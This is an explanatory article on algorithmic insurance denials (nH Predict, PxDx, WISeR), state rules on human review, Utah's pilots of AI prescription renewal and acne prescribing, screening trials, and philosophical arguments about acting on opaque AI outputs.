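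By August 2026 the parties were arguing over damages. The plaintiffs want compensation for premiums they say they overpaid, arguing that a plan with algorithmic denials is worth less than the one they bought. According to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. HEALTH CARE un-covered reported in the autumn that the company had filed a new answer and the case was moving towards a decision on class certification, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

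### The "90% error rate"

The 90% error rate that news reports and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint, where it is the share of denial appeals that patients won. The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Among 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about whether the other 9,980 denials were correct.

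The general relationship is:

share of denials that are wrong = a × r + (1 − a) × u

Here a is the share of denials that patients appeal, r is the share of those appeals that succeed, and u is the share of unappealed denials that are wrong. The formula counts every reversed denial as an error. Nobody has measured u, so setting it to 0 and then to 100% gives the lowest and highest possible answers.

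| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Possible share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict, as the plaintiffs allege | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% to almost 100% |
| Medicare Advantage requests for advance approval, 2023 | 12% | over 80% | about 10% to 98% |
| Requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |

The second row uses figures from HEALTH CARE un-covered. The third comes from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG).

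Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case unappealed denials would be justified more often than appealed ones. But patients who are confused, exhausted or alone may be the least able to appeal, and they may need care the most. Reversals are also an imperfect measure of error. An insurer may reverse a denial because the facility has sent better records, and an appeal may fail even though the denial was wrong. Lokken's appeals failed, so his denial would count as correct in the 90% figure.

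A 95% reversal rate is still a serious warning. HHS OIG concluded that insurers had initially refused some patients care they needed, and it was concerned about the denials that nobody appealed. Even patients who win an appeal have usually waited in hospital for the result, often for five or six days, according to HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026). To estimate what share of unappealed denials were wrong, independent clinicians would have to examine a random sample of them. TechTarget reported in *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests* that the inspector general plans to review a sample of case files.

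The same figures are weak evidence about nH Predict. NaviHealth denied 14% of the requests for nursing-facility admission that it handled, compared with 11% when insurers reviewed requests themselves, and insurers overturned 97% of its denials on appeal. The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth's $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors* (2026) links these rates to the algorithm. But the inspector general's summary names only the contractor, and the data are from June 2024, more than a year after UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the tool for admissions. UnitedHealth also denied 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation facilities and 71% for long-term care hospitals. NaviHealth says it does not use nH Predict for either, and if that is true, an insurer can have very high denial rates without the algorithm.

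### Cigna's PxDx and Medicare's WISeR

The insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx to compare the diagnosis code on a claim with the tests and procedures it accepts for that diagnosis. Claims that do not match go to a doctor to reject. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 claims take about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes a claim.

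Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so if the figure is right, the doctors' approval was prior review in name only. Cigna has replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool without AI, and that it denies nobody care because it applies after treatment. A patient whose claim is denied may still receive the bill. The software's simplicity does not justify the review either. A list of code pairs is about as easy to interpret as software can be, but that does not help a doctor who opens no files. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October 2026 patients asked a federal court in California to approve a class of three million people.

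The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model brings AI-assisted review into traditional Medicare, which has seldom required approval in advance. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes the model as a six-year pilot that began in six states on 1 January 2026. Technology companies review requests for services that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) considers prone to fraud or waste, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. CMS states that "appropriately licensed clinicians" make every recommendation not to pay.

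That assurance covers the reviewers' qualifications but includes no minimum time per case and no figure for how often they disagree with the software. The companies that employ the reviewers can also earn money from a refusal that isn't overturned, because CMS pays them a share of the spending their reviews avert, adjusted for measures of quality.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, alleges that WISeR has produced inappropriately high denial rates. In March 2026 it sued CMS for records on the model's design, safeguards, vendors and performance. A high denial rate could mean that the software is faulty or that doctors overuse the services, which CMS chose because it suspected waste. Telling these explanations apart would require data on individual decisions and their results on appeal.

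### Rules on who must decide

Regulators have responded mainly by specifying who must make a denial and what that person must consider.

| Rule | Applies to | What it requires of the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare coverage rule, in force from 2024 | Medicare Advantage plans | A physician or other professional with relevant expertise reviews each denial on medical grounds, using the patient's own history, clinical notes and doctor's recommendations |
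| California's SB 1120, in force from 2025 | Health plans and insurers that the state regulates | A licensed physician or other competent professional decides whether care is necessary after considering similar evidence; software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground |
| Texas's SB 815, passed in 2025 | Reviewers under state insurance law | They may not use an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly" |
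| Arizona's HB 2175, in force from July 2026 | Health insurers that the state regulates | A medical director reviews each medical denial individually, uses independent judgment and may not rely solely on another source's recommendation |

In 2024 guidance on the Medicare rule, CMS said that insurers may use tools like nH Predict to predict a length of stay, but may not end care on the prediction alone. The insurer must first reassess the patient and find that he or she no longer meets the criteria. The denials in the Lokken case date from 2022 to March 2024, so most came before the rule took effect.

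Insurers can easily satisfy the wording of a ban on using AI as the only basis for a denial, because any physician's signature supplies a second basis. Texas's wording is stricter but harder to apply, because a court would have to decide whether a tool that only sets the date of a review has "partly" made the denial that follows. Arizona's requirement of independent judgment comes closest to describing meaningful oversight, but an inspector can't tell from a signed form whether the judgment was independent. None of the four sets a minimum time per case.

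The state laws would also give little protection to someone in Lokken's position, because federal law generally overrides state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. Members of those plans depend instead on the Medicare rule and the terms of their contracts.

Enforcement requires evidence of how reviewers apply the criteria, and insurers' own audits may not provide it. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported in November 2026 that UnitedHealth's latest internal review had found minor issues in how the company develops its medical policies but had not evaluated how staff apply them. A regulator testing the physicians' review could ask for the date the software projected, the date cover ended, the minutes the physician spent and the decision in every case. If cover nearly always ended on the projected date and physicians hardly ever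 approved more days, the insurer would have to explain what their review had added.

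## What happens when human review is withdrawn

A doctor who approves a case in about a second, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did, adds very little to the software's decision. A hospital, insurer or regulator can respond by making the review thorough or by reducing it. Researchers have tested reduced review on two narrow tasks, screening for diabetic eye disease and reading mammograms, and Utah plans to try it with prescriptions.

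### Eye screening without a reader

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, often without early symptoms. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result for this disease without a clinician reading the image. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then refers the patient to a specialist, recommends another screening in 12 months or indicates that better photographs are needed.

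Abràmoff and colleagues published the pivotal trial that year. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where staff with no experience of retinal imaging operated the camera after brief training. An independent reading centre decided who had the disease, using wider photographs and scans that the software did not receive. The system flagged 173 of the 198 participants with more than mild disease, a sensitivity of 87%, and its specificity was about 90%. The 25 people it missed would normally wait a year for their next test. The disease usually progresses slowly, so this delay is less dangerous than a missed case of sepsis, which can kill overnight.

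Results outside the pivotal trial vary more. In 2021 Lee and colleagues ran seven commercial systems on images from nearly 24,000 US veterans and found sensitivities from 51% to 86%. A clinic therefore can't assume one company's trial result applies to another's product.

The clearest benefit is that more people get screened. In a 2024 randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues, every young person offered an autonomous eye exam during a diabetes appointment completed it, while 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way had an exam within six months. If the disease is equally common in both groups, a test with 87% sensitivity that everyone takes finds about four times as much disease as a perfect test that 22% of people take.

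### Fewer readers in Swedish breast screening

The MASAI trial removed only part of the human review. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or a process in which software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

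Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. They found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so the higher count does not prove that radiologists using AI missed fewer dangerous ones. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due.

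In the trial's 2026 report, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that screening with AI was not appreciably worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

MASAI shows that a hospital can safely remove much of the human work if it keeps two readers for the riskiest cases and then counts the cancers that everyone missed. It does not show that a screening programme can do without radiologists, because at least one of them read every mammogram. Both MASAI and the eye trial checked results against evidence of disease, whereas Utah's pilots rely mainly on whether doctors agree with the software.

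### What Utah waived for Doctronic

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic, a telehealth company. Although the agreement is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. It lasts 12 months, until late October 2026, and can be extended once by up to 12 more.

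Utah normally prohibits practising medicine without a licence, but the state's licensing division agreed not to enforce that rule when Doctronic's software renews a prescription. It also agreed not to discipline a doctor named as the prescriber on such a renewal who relies on the software and never deals with the patient. After the early phases, a prescription can therefore carry the name of a doctor who has not looked at the case. UnitedHealth and other insurers maintain that the physician who signs a denial has reviewed it, whereas Utah's agreement openly drops the review requirement for renewals.

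The software may renew about 190 common drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A renewal proceeds in these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records, for a more recent prescription.
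3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or escalates the case to a physician.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can also refer it to a physician.

The agreement leaves an injured patient's legal remedies intact. However, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be held liable for malpractice, denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. The Office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

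Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the software to the same standard as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Such a policy normally pays only when the company is liable, so a disclaimer that a court upheld could have left the insurer with little to pay. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet worked out whether the company has the same responsibility as a signing doctor.

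### The three phases

The agreement reduces human review in stages:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the prescription has gone out |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Phase one is prior review, and the software becomes autonomous in phase two.

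Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in phase two. But the agreement requires a check of every case, and an April 2026 state letter also describes physician review soon after each prescription goes out.

Accounts of phase one also differ. Becker's Hospital Review reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. A state spokesperson told MedPage Today the same, according to a repost by Awesome Capital (2026). The agreement, however, specifies 250 patients in all. The Office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the state may have since adopted a stricter rule. The agreement's drug list uses at least nine broad classes, such as cardiovascular drugs and blood thinners. If the spokesperson meant those classes, doctors would have to approve at least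 2,250 prescriptions before phase two.

The agreement also lists measures, such as the rate at which physicians agree with the software, but sets no pass mark for them. The Utah Department of Commerce set firmer terms for Legion, whose software renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. The department requires more than 98% agreement over Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000.

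Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic was still in phase one seven months into the pilot, so a doctor was approving every renewal. Becker's Hospital Review had described the programme in January as working "without physician involvement", which was its eventual aim. By then, the pilot had produced evidence about the software's recommendations, but none about what happens to patients when nobody approves those recommendations first.

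### What the reviewing doctors found

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28% to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. For every 100 requests, this gives roughly:

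| Software's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 66 | 6 | 72 |
| Escalate | 19 | 9 | 28 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The six renewals in the top row matter most for safety, because in phase three most such prescriptions would go straight to the pharmacy. The nine overcautious escalations delay patients but are unlikely to harm them. The state's Office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

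The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the company was in effect assessing its own work, though the state has since begun an independent review. Fierce Healthcare also describes the sample as small.

The first physician approved 91% of the recommended renewals, and Doctronic had a second physician review the rest. At least one of the two approved 97% of the total. This procedure could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody reviewed the first physician's approvals, some of which a second physician might have rejected.

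The second look shows how often doctors disagree with each other. In about two-thirds of the disputed cases, the second physician sided with the software against the first. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with one another. The 9% is therefore not an error rate, since a cautious doctor may ask for a blood test that a colleague considers unnecessary. But if Utah counts agreement the same way for both companies, neither 91% nor 97% would have met the 98% it requires of Legion.

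### What agreement with physicians can measure

A high agreement rate shows that the software usually makes the decision a doctor would make from the same information. Comparing their decisions helps find rules that doctors reject, such as renewing a drug despite a reported side effect. It cannot show whether the information is complete or whether the decision is good for the patient.

Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis of kidney disease, the doctor would not know about it either, and both the software and the doctor might approve a dose that had become too high. According to the state's memorandum, a dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected, but not the patient's blood pressure, kidney function or pregnancy status, or a specialist's note that they should stop taking the drug.

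Agreement between the doctor and the software also depends on how carefully the doctor checks, and automation bias can inflate it. Utah's terms for Doctronic do not require reviewers to reach their own decision before seeing the software's.

Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. So the two often recommended the same treatment despite different diagnoses, at least one of which must have been wrong. Urgent care also involves new complaints, so the study is weak evidence about long-term drugs.

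In the eye trial, by contrast, the reading centre had better images than the software, so it could find disease that a doctor looking at the software's images might have missed. A similar check on renewals would compare the software's decisions with patients' full medical records, then follow the patients to see who came to harm.

### What the numbers can rule out

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. The true rate could still be well above zero, because a run of 250 good cases can happen by luck. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no serious error in n cases is:

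(1 − p)ⁿ

At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest plausible rate is the one for which this chance is 5%. For a large n, that rate is close to 3 ÷ n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Cases reviewed without a serious error | Highest plausible rate of serious errors |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if reviewers found no serious errors in phase one, the software might still make one in about every 83 renewals. If they found none in phase two, that limit would fall to about one in 400. If the service then handled 100,000 renewals a year, the review could not rule out as many as 240 serious errors annually, though the true number might be zero.

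These limits are optimistic because they assume that reviewers recognise every serious error and that later patients resemble the early ones. They also apply to all the drugs together. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, doctors would see little more than one patient per drug on average, and perhaps only a handful taking blood thinners, where a mistake can cause a fatal bleed. Under the spokesperson's version of phase one, doctors would review 250 prescriptions in each class, which would give every class its own 1.2% limit.

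In phase three, doctors review a monthly sample. Suppose that one renewal in 1,000 is harmful and that doctors review 100 of the 1,000 renewals each month. The chance that their sample contains at least one harmful renewal is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

If they review only 50, the lowest share the agreement allows, the chance is 4.9%. Both figures assume the doctor recognises the harm. A reviewer who catches 40% of errors, as in the earlier worked examples, would find one in about 3.9% of months even with a sample of 100.

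Over a year of such sampling, the chance that doctors review at least one harmful renewal rises to 70%. By then there would have been about 12 harmful renewals, of which doctors would have reviewed only one or two. A busier service would give doctors a larger sample and an earlier warning, but about nine in ten harmful renewals would still go unreviewed.

Sampling works much better for common faults. If 5% of renewals were faulty, a sample of 100 would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to notice when the software starts to go wrong often. To detect rare, severe harm, the state needs other sources, such as hospital admissions, pharmacists' reports and complaints. The agreement requires Doctronic to report bad outcomes of which it "becomes aware", but a patient who bleeds at home and goes to hospital may never tell the company.

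Doctors could also review a larger share of the riskier renewals. If there were few enough renewals of blood thinners, reviewing every one of them and 2% of antihistamine renewals would take no more time than sampling all renewals at a single rate. MASAI similarly kept a second radiologist for the mammograms with the highest risk scores.

Software updates create a further problem because the agreement defines its three phases by number of patients and does not restart the count when the software changes. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, since doctors had found it overcautious. That may help patients, but the tuned version would approve cases that the tested version escalated, and these are probably harder than average.

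### First prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and let software issue first prescriptions, which require it to assess the condition itself rather than continue a treatment that a doctor chose. Nolla Health's app issues these prescriptions to adults with mild to moderate acne. The patient answers a questionnaire and photographs their face. The software scores the acne and chooses one of eight creams or gels, according to Entrepreneur's *Utah’s Breakout Star Is an AI App That Writes Acne Prescriptions*.

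The one-year Utah pilot began on 5 October. Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* gives about 500 for the second stage, which may be the total for both stages. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that two Utah-licensed doctors review each prescription in the first stage. Nolla must tell the state about adverse events within 24 hours and report how often the software agrees with the doctors.

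Nolla reports that its software agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. An agreement test on only 100 patients gives weak evidence of a system's true agreement rate, even if the passing threshold sounds strict. Suppose a system passes if doctors agree with at least 95 of its first 100 prescriptions. A system with a true agreement rate of 93% would pass by chance about 29% of the time, and one with a true rate of 96% would fail about 21% of the time. Legion's test uses 250 requests, which makes such errors less likely but still possible.

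The pilot's narrow scope protects Nolla's patients more than the statistics do. It excludes pills, severe acne, pregnancy and weakened immune systems, and the wrong cream will usually cause irritation or delay effective treatment rather than cause lasting injury. But some of these exclusions depend on the patient's answers, and a patient may not yet know she is pregnant.

Nolla is one of three pilots that Utah added that month. The others cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

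### The case for withdrawing review

Supporters argue that many patients now get no review because they get no care. The state's memorandum cites estimates that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that missed medication is linked to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, Doctronic's founders conclude that "the status quo is the biggest risk".

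AI renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. One of the founders attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including being unable to afford the drug, and many other patients stop taking pills they already have. A benefit is still plausible, especially for someone who would otherwise run out of blood pressure tablets while waiting weeks for an appointment. About three months after launch, the state had no robust evidence of this benefit, which it expected to measure in the later phases, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

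Cost is part of the same argument. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal and $39 for a video consultation. Nolla charges about $5 a month, plus around $50 a month for the medicine, while a dermatology visit typically costs $150 to $300. According to 890 KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*, Nolla claims that Utah patients wait an average of 61 days for a dermatologist and that 11 counties have none.

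Supporters also point out that in primary care, a covering doctor often works through a queue of refill requests with little attention to each patient's recent results. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval. If the software asks every patient about side effects and interactions, it may check more than the doctor it replaces. The memorandum concedes, however, that precise national data on how carefully doctors review renewals are limited, so nobody can yet show that the software checks more carefully.

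### The case against

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The board had learned of the pilot only after it launched (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because the dose may need to change or the drug may no longer be the best choice. Patients who keep renewing without that reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

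This objection applies to careless doctors as well as to software. A busy doctor may reassess a patient no more than Doctronic does before renewing a prescription. But the doctor's office usually has the patient's records and can insist on an appointment. A patient who renews through an app may stop visiting the office. Doctronic limits how many refills a patient can get before seeing a clinician, which reduces the risk if the limit is low enough.

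The state declined the request the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said the pilot was safe because a physician was reviewing every renewal in phase one. That was a good reason to continue phase one, but it does not justify phases two and three, which gradually remove that review. The state did promise that the software would have to show consistent safety before the pilot moved on.

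The memorandum has the same weakness. It advises against requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record, partly because doctors were still approving every renewal. Its other main reason is that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record matters most. Yet it also describes kidney tests as relevant for metformin, which is on the list. It proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and requiring current laboratory results and regular physician visits for patients on certain blood thinners. These precautions are sensible, and they suggest that the original list was too broad. According to its slides, the state has since removed one drug and tightened the requirements on medical records.

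Withdrawing review is also risky because one faulty rule in the software can affect every patient it applies to, whereas a careless doctor may harm a few. Doctronic has committed to logging each decision point, so once someone finds the fault, the company should be able to identify the affected patients and correct the rule for everyone. The danger is greatest between the first harmful renewal and its discovery, and with monthly sampling that period may be very long.

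According to TechTarget, Mello warns that a successful pilot can lead to "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted tool without the scrutiny it faced at first. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs, and Nolla's medical adviser would like to treat patients from the age of 13. The state's slides asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

*Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state is bringing in outsiders to assess the programmes. These evaluators could learn much more from a comparison group than from measuring the agreement rate again. Once the software had passed phase two, for instance, the state could randomly assign eligible requests to AI renewal or to a doctor, then count missed doses, emergency visits and deaths in both groups. Serious harm from a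 renewal is probably rare, so the trial would need many thousands of patients, far more than the 1,250 in the first two phases.

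## Whether acting on an unexplained output can be justified

Even if Utah's evaluators ran a large trial and found that patients did as well with the software as with a doctor, a clinician could still ask whether it is right to act on an output that nobody can explain. Some philosophers think good results are enough to justify doing so, while others think clinicians also owe patients reasons.

### The argument from tested accuracy

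The best-known defence of opaque systems comes from the philosopher Alex John London, who published it in 2019. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors are justified in using a treatment whose mechanism nobody understands if careful tests show that it does more good than harm.
2. An opaque AI system that has passed careful tests is like such a treatment in every way that matters.
3. Doctors are therefore justified in using the system.

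*Black-box assisted medical decisions* opposes most use of opaque systems by physicians. It says the best objection to its view is that doctors already use treatments they cannot explain, and it repeats London's examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium for decades to treat mental illness, and researchers still cannot explain why it helps.

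London also doubts that explanations deserve the confidence people place in them. According to *The Deception of Certainty*, he argues that some treatments rested on causal theories that later proved wrong, and that rigorous tests are a better guide than the theories. In radical mastectomies, for example, surgeons removed as much tissue as they could because they believed this would stop breast cancer from returning, but trials later showed that the theory was false. Before those trials, a surgeon could have given a patient a clear and sincere but mistaken reason for the operation.

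On this view, choosing a less accurate model because people can read it may be a "lethal prejudice". If an opaque image reader finds 85 of 100 cancers and a readable one finds 80, choosing the readable one leaves five more patients undiagnosed. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer the system they can interpret, and a correct alert doesn't help a patient if the doctor ignores it. If doctors acted on 80% of the opaque system's correct alerts and 90% of the readable one's, they would treat 68 cancers with the first and 72 with the second. Whether doctors behave this way needs to be tested. The prescribing experiment described earlier found that an added explanation made no significant difference, but it did not test a model that doctors could read.

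Critics of opaque models often cite the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. A defender of tested accuracy can answer that the danger came from using the model for a decision nobody had tested, and that each system should be approved only for the exact decision on which it has been tested successfully. But the researchers noticed the danger only because they could read a rule, whereas finding it through a trial of the neural network would have required sending people with asthma home.

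### Whether a drug is a fair comparison

London's argument is weakest where it compares tested software to a tested drug. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out that aspirin works the same way year after year, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new data. The conditions an algorithm learned from can also change. In their example, a model learns that patients from one postcode tend to have severe cancer, because a toxic factory is nearby. Five years later the factory closes, but the model still rates those patients' cancers as severe. Surgeons may then remove tumours that would never have caused trouble, and nobody can easily tell, because these patients survive, just as they would if the surgery had saved them. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would expose this overtreatment.

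Software's performance also varies more from place to place than a drug's. Blackman's 2025 review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, quotes the objection that researchers often expect a drug's effect in a trial to carry over to ordinary practice, but can't expect this of a machine-learning model, which may do much worse at another hospital in the same city. The first Epic sepsis model, for example, performed unevenly across hospitals.

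Drug trial results don't always apply to other patients either. Patients in a clinic are often older and sicker than those in the trial, and doctors adjust for this using judgment that nobody has tested. With software, unlike a pill, a hospital can also stay on one version, run it on its own patients before acting on its outputs, and keep every output for checking. So the comparison supports a narrower claim, that tests can justify relying on one version of a system, for one decision, with patients like those in the tests, while somebody continues to check the results. Lunde's search for trials showed that few systems have met even the basic condition.

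*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* compares AI with a radiography machine instead of a drug. Only specialists may operate such a machine, because it can fail in ways the operator has to control, and the paper concludes that users of complex tools need some knowledge of how those tools work inside. This is a good argument for teaching clinicians where a system tends to fail, but it does not show that they need an explanation of every output, since a radiographer can avoid a blurred image without fully understanding the detector's physics.

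A doctor who prescribes lithium cannot explain how it works, but she can explain why she is giving it to this patient, because he has had two manic episodes and lithium helped similar patients in trials. With an opaque diagnosis, she cannot explain why the system singled out this patient, and trials of the system do not change that. She can still offer a statistical reason, for example that about a third of patients with this alert have sepsis. Laboratory tests provide the same kind of reason, which is enough to justify taking blood cultures but is a much weaker basis for removing an organ.

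### Reliable processes and justified belief

A second defence makes no comparison with drugs. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, build on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. Someone with good eyesight is justified in believing that a bus is coming, even if she knows nothing about optics. Durán and Jongsma imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the system is reliable, and four kinds of evidence can show this without anyone reading the algorithm:

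- comparisons of its outputs with known solutions and experimental data;
- checks on whether a result reflects the disease or merely the way the developers built the model;
- its record of successful and failed use;
- the judgment of experts.

They also argue that explanation methods cannot give a doctor a reason to trust an output. Such a method is usually another algorithm, so the doctor needs a reason to trust that one too, and explaining the explanation would raise the same problem. The argument works well against heat maps, because people have to test by experiment whether they reflect how the model reached its output. It does not work against interpretable models, because the calculation a person reads is the one that produced the score.

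Véliz and colleagues noticed that Durán and Jongsma seem to waver on this point, since one passage calls transparency necessary but not sufficient for reliability. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) reaffirm that their approach is an alternative to opening the algorithm. They add that other evidence can be added to the list, such as measures of how uncertain the system is.

A harder problem is that a system's reliability is an average over many patients and may not hold for the one a doctor is treating. Suppose a system is right for 95% of 900 typical patients and 60% of 100 patients with an unusual form of the disease. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%. If a doctor's patient has the unusual form, the process she is relying on is right 91.5% of the time when described as "diagnosing patients", but 60% of the time when described as "diagnosing patients like this one". Reliabilism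 itself has no rule for choosing between these descriptions, which philosophers call the generality problem. In practice the doctor should use the narrowest group for which good data exist, but she may not know that her patient belongs to it.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives an example from multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Diagnosis depends partly on whether plasma cells of a certain kind make up at least 10% of a sample. A model could do well on typical plasma cells but fail on the abnormal ones most common in aggressive disease, where a correct result matters most. Because plasma cells may be only 1% to 15% of the sample, a model can also achieve high overall accuracy by recognising the other cells.

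Gitau also questions what such a model's accuracy measures. Experienced specialists disagree over borderline cells, and developers often settle the matter by majority vote. A model with 94% accuracy by this standard agrees with the majority 94% of the time, but it may be right about the disease more or less often. The objection applies equally to a doctor whose skill is measured by the same consensus. Still, it weakens one of Durán and Jongsma's four kinds of evidence and is a reason to check predictions against patients' later outcomes.

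The doctor also needs access to the evidence. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* examines what would justify a physician's belief that the sepsis predictor she uses is trustworthy. A hospital that bought a system on the strength of the vendor's figures might have a reliable one by luck, but it would have no more reason to trust its system than a hospital that bought an unreliable one on the same basis.

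Durán and Jongsma do not think reliability alone justifies acting on an output. A doctor may be justified in believing that a patient has cancer but not in giving chemotherapy, because the decision to treat depends on the patient's wishes and on which risks are acceptable.

### Shared decisions and trust

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that two of a doctor's duties can conflict. A doctor who knows of a source that is more accurate, more reliable and better informed than she is should normally follow it, as a general practitioner follows a specialist's reading of a scan. But patient-centred care also requires doctor and patient to decide together, with a shared understanding of how the symptoms bear on diagnosis and treatment. If the better source is opaque, a doctor who follows it cannot provide that understanding.

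They do not claim that AI prevents doctors from respecting patients' values. If the system recommends the most effective treatment and the patient wants a gentler one, the doctor and patient can look for an alternative. But they can no longer reason together about why the system made its recommendation.

The duty to follow the system depends on the assumption that future AI will be better informed than any doctor. Bjerring and Busch describe an eye-referral network with an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best retina specialists in the study. The gap between the network and clinicians narrowed considerably when they could also see patients' histories and notes. A doctor who has information that the system lacks has a weaker duty to follow it.

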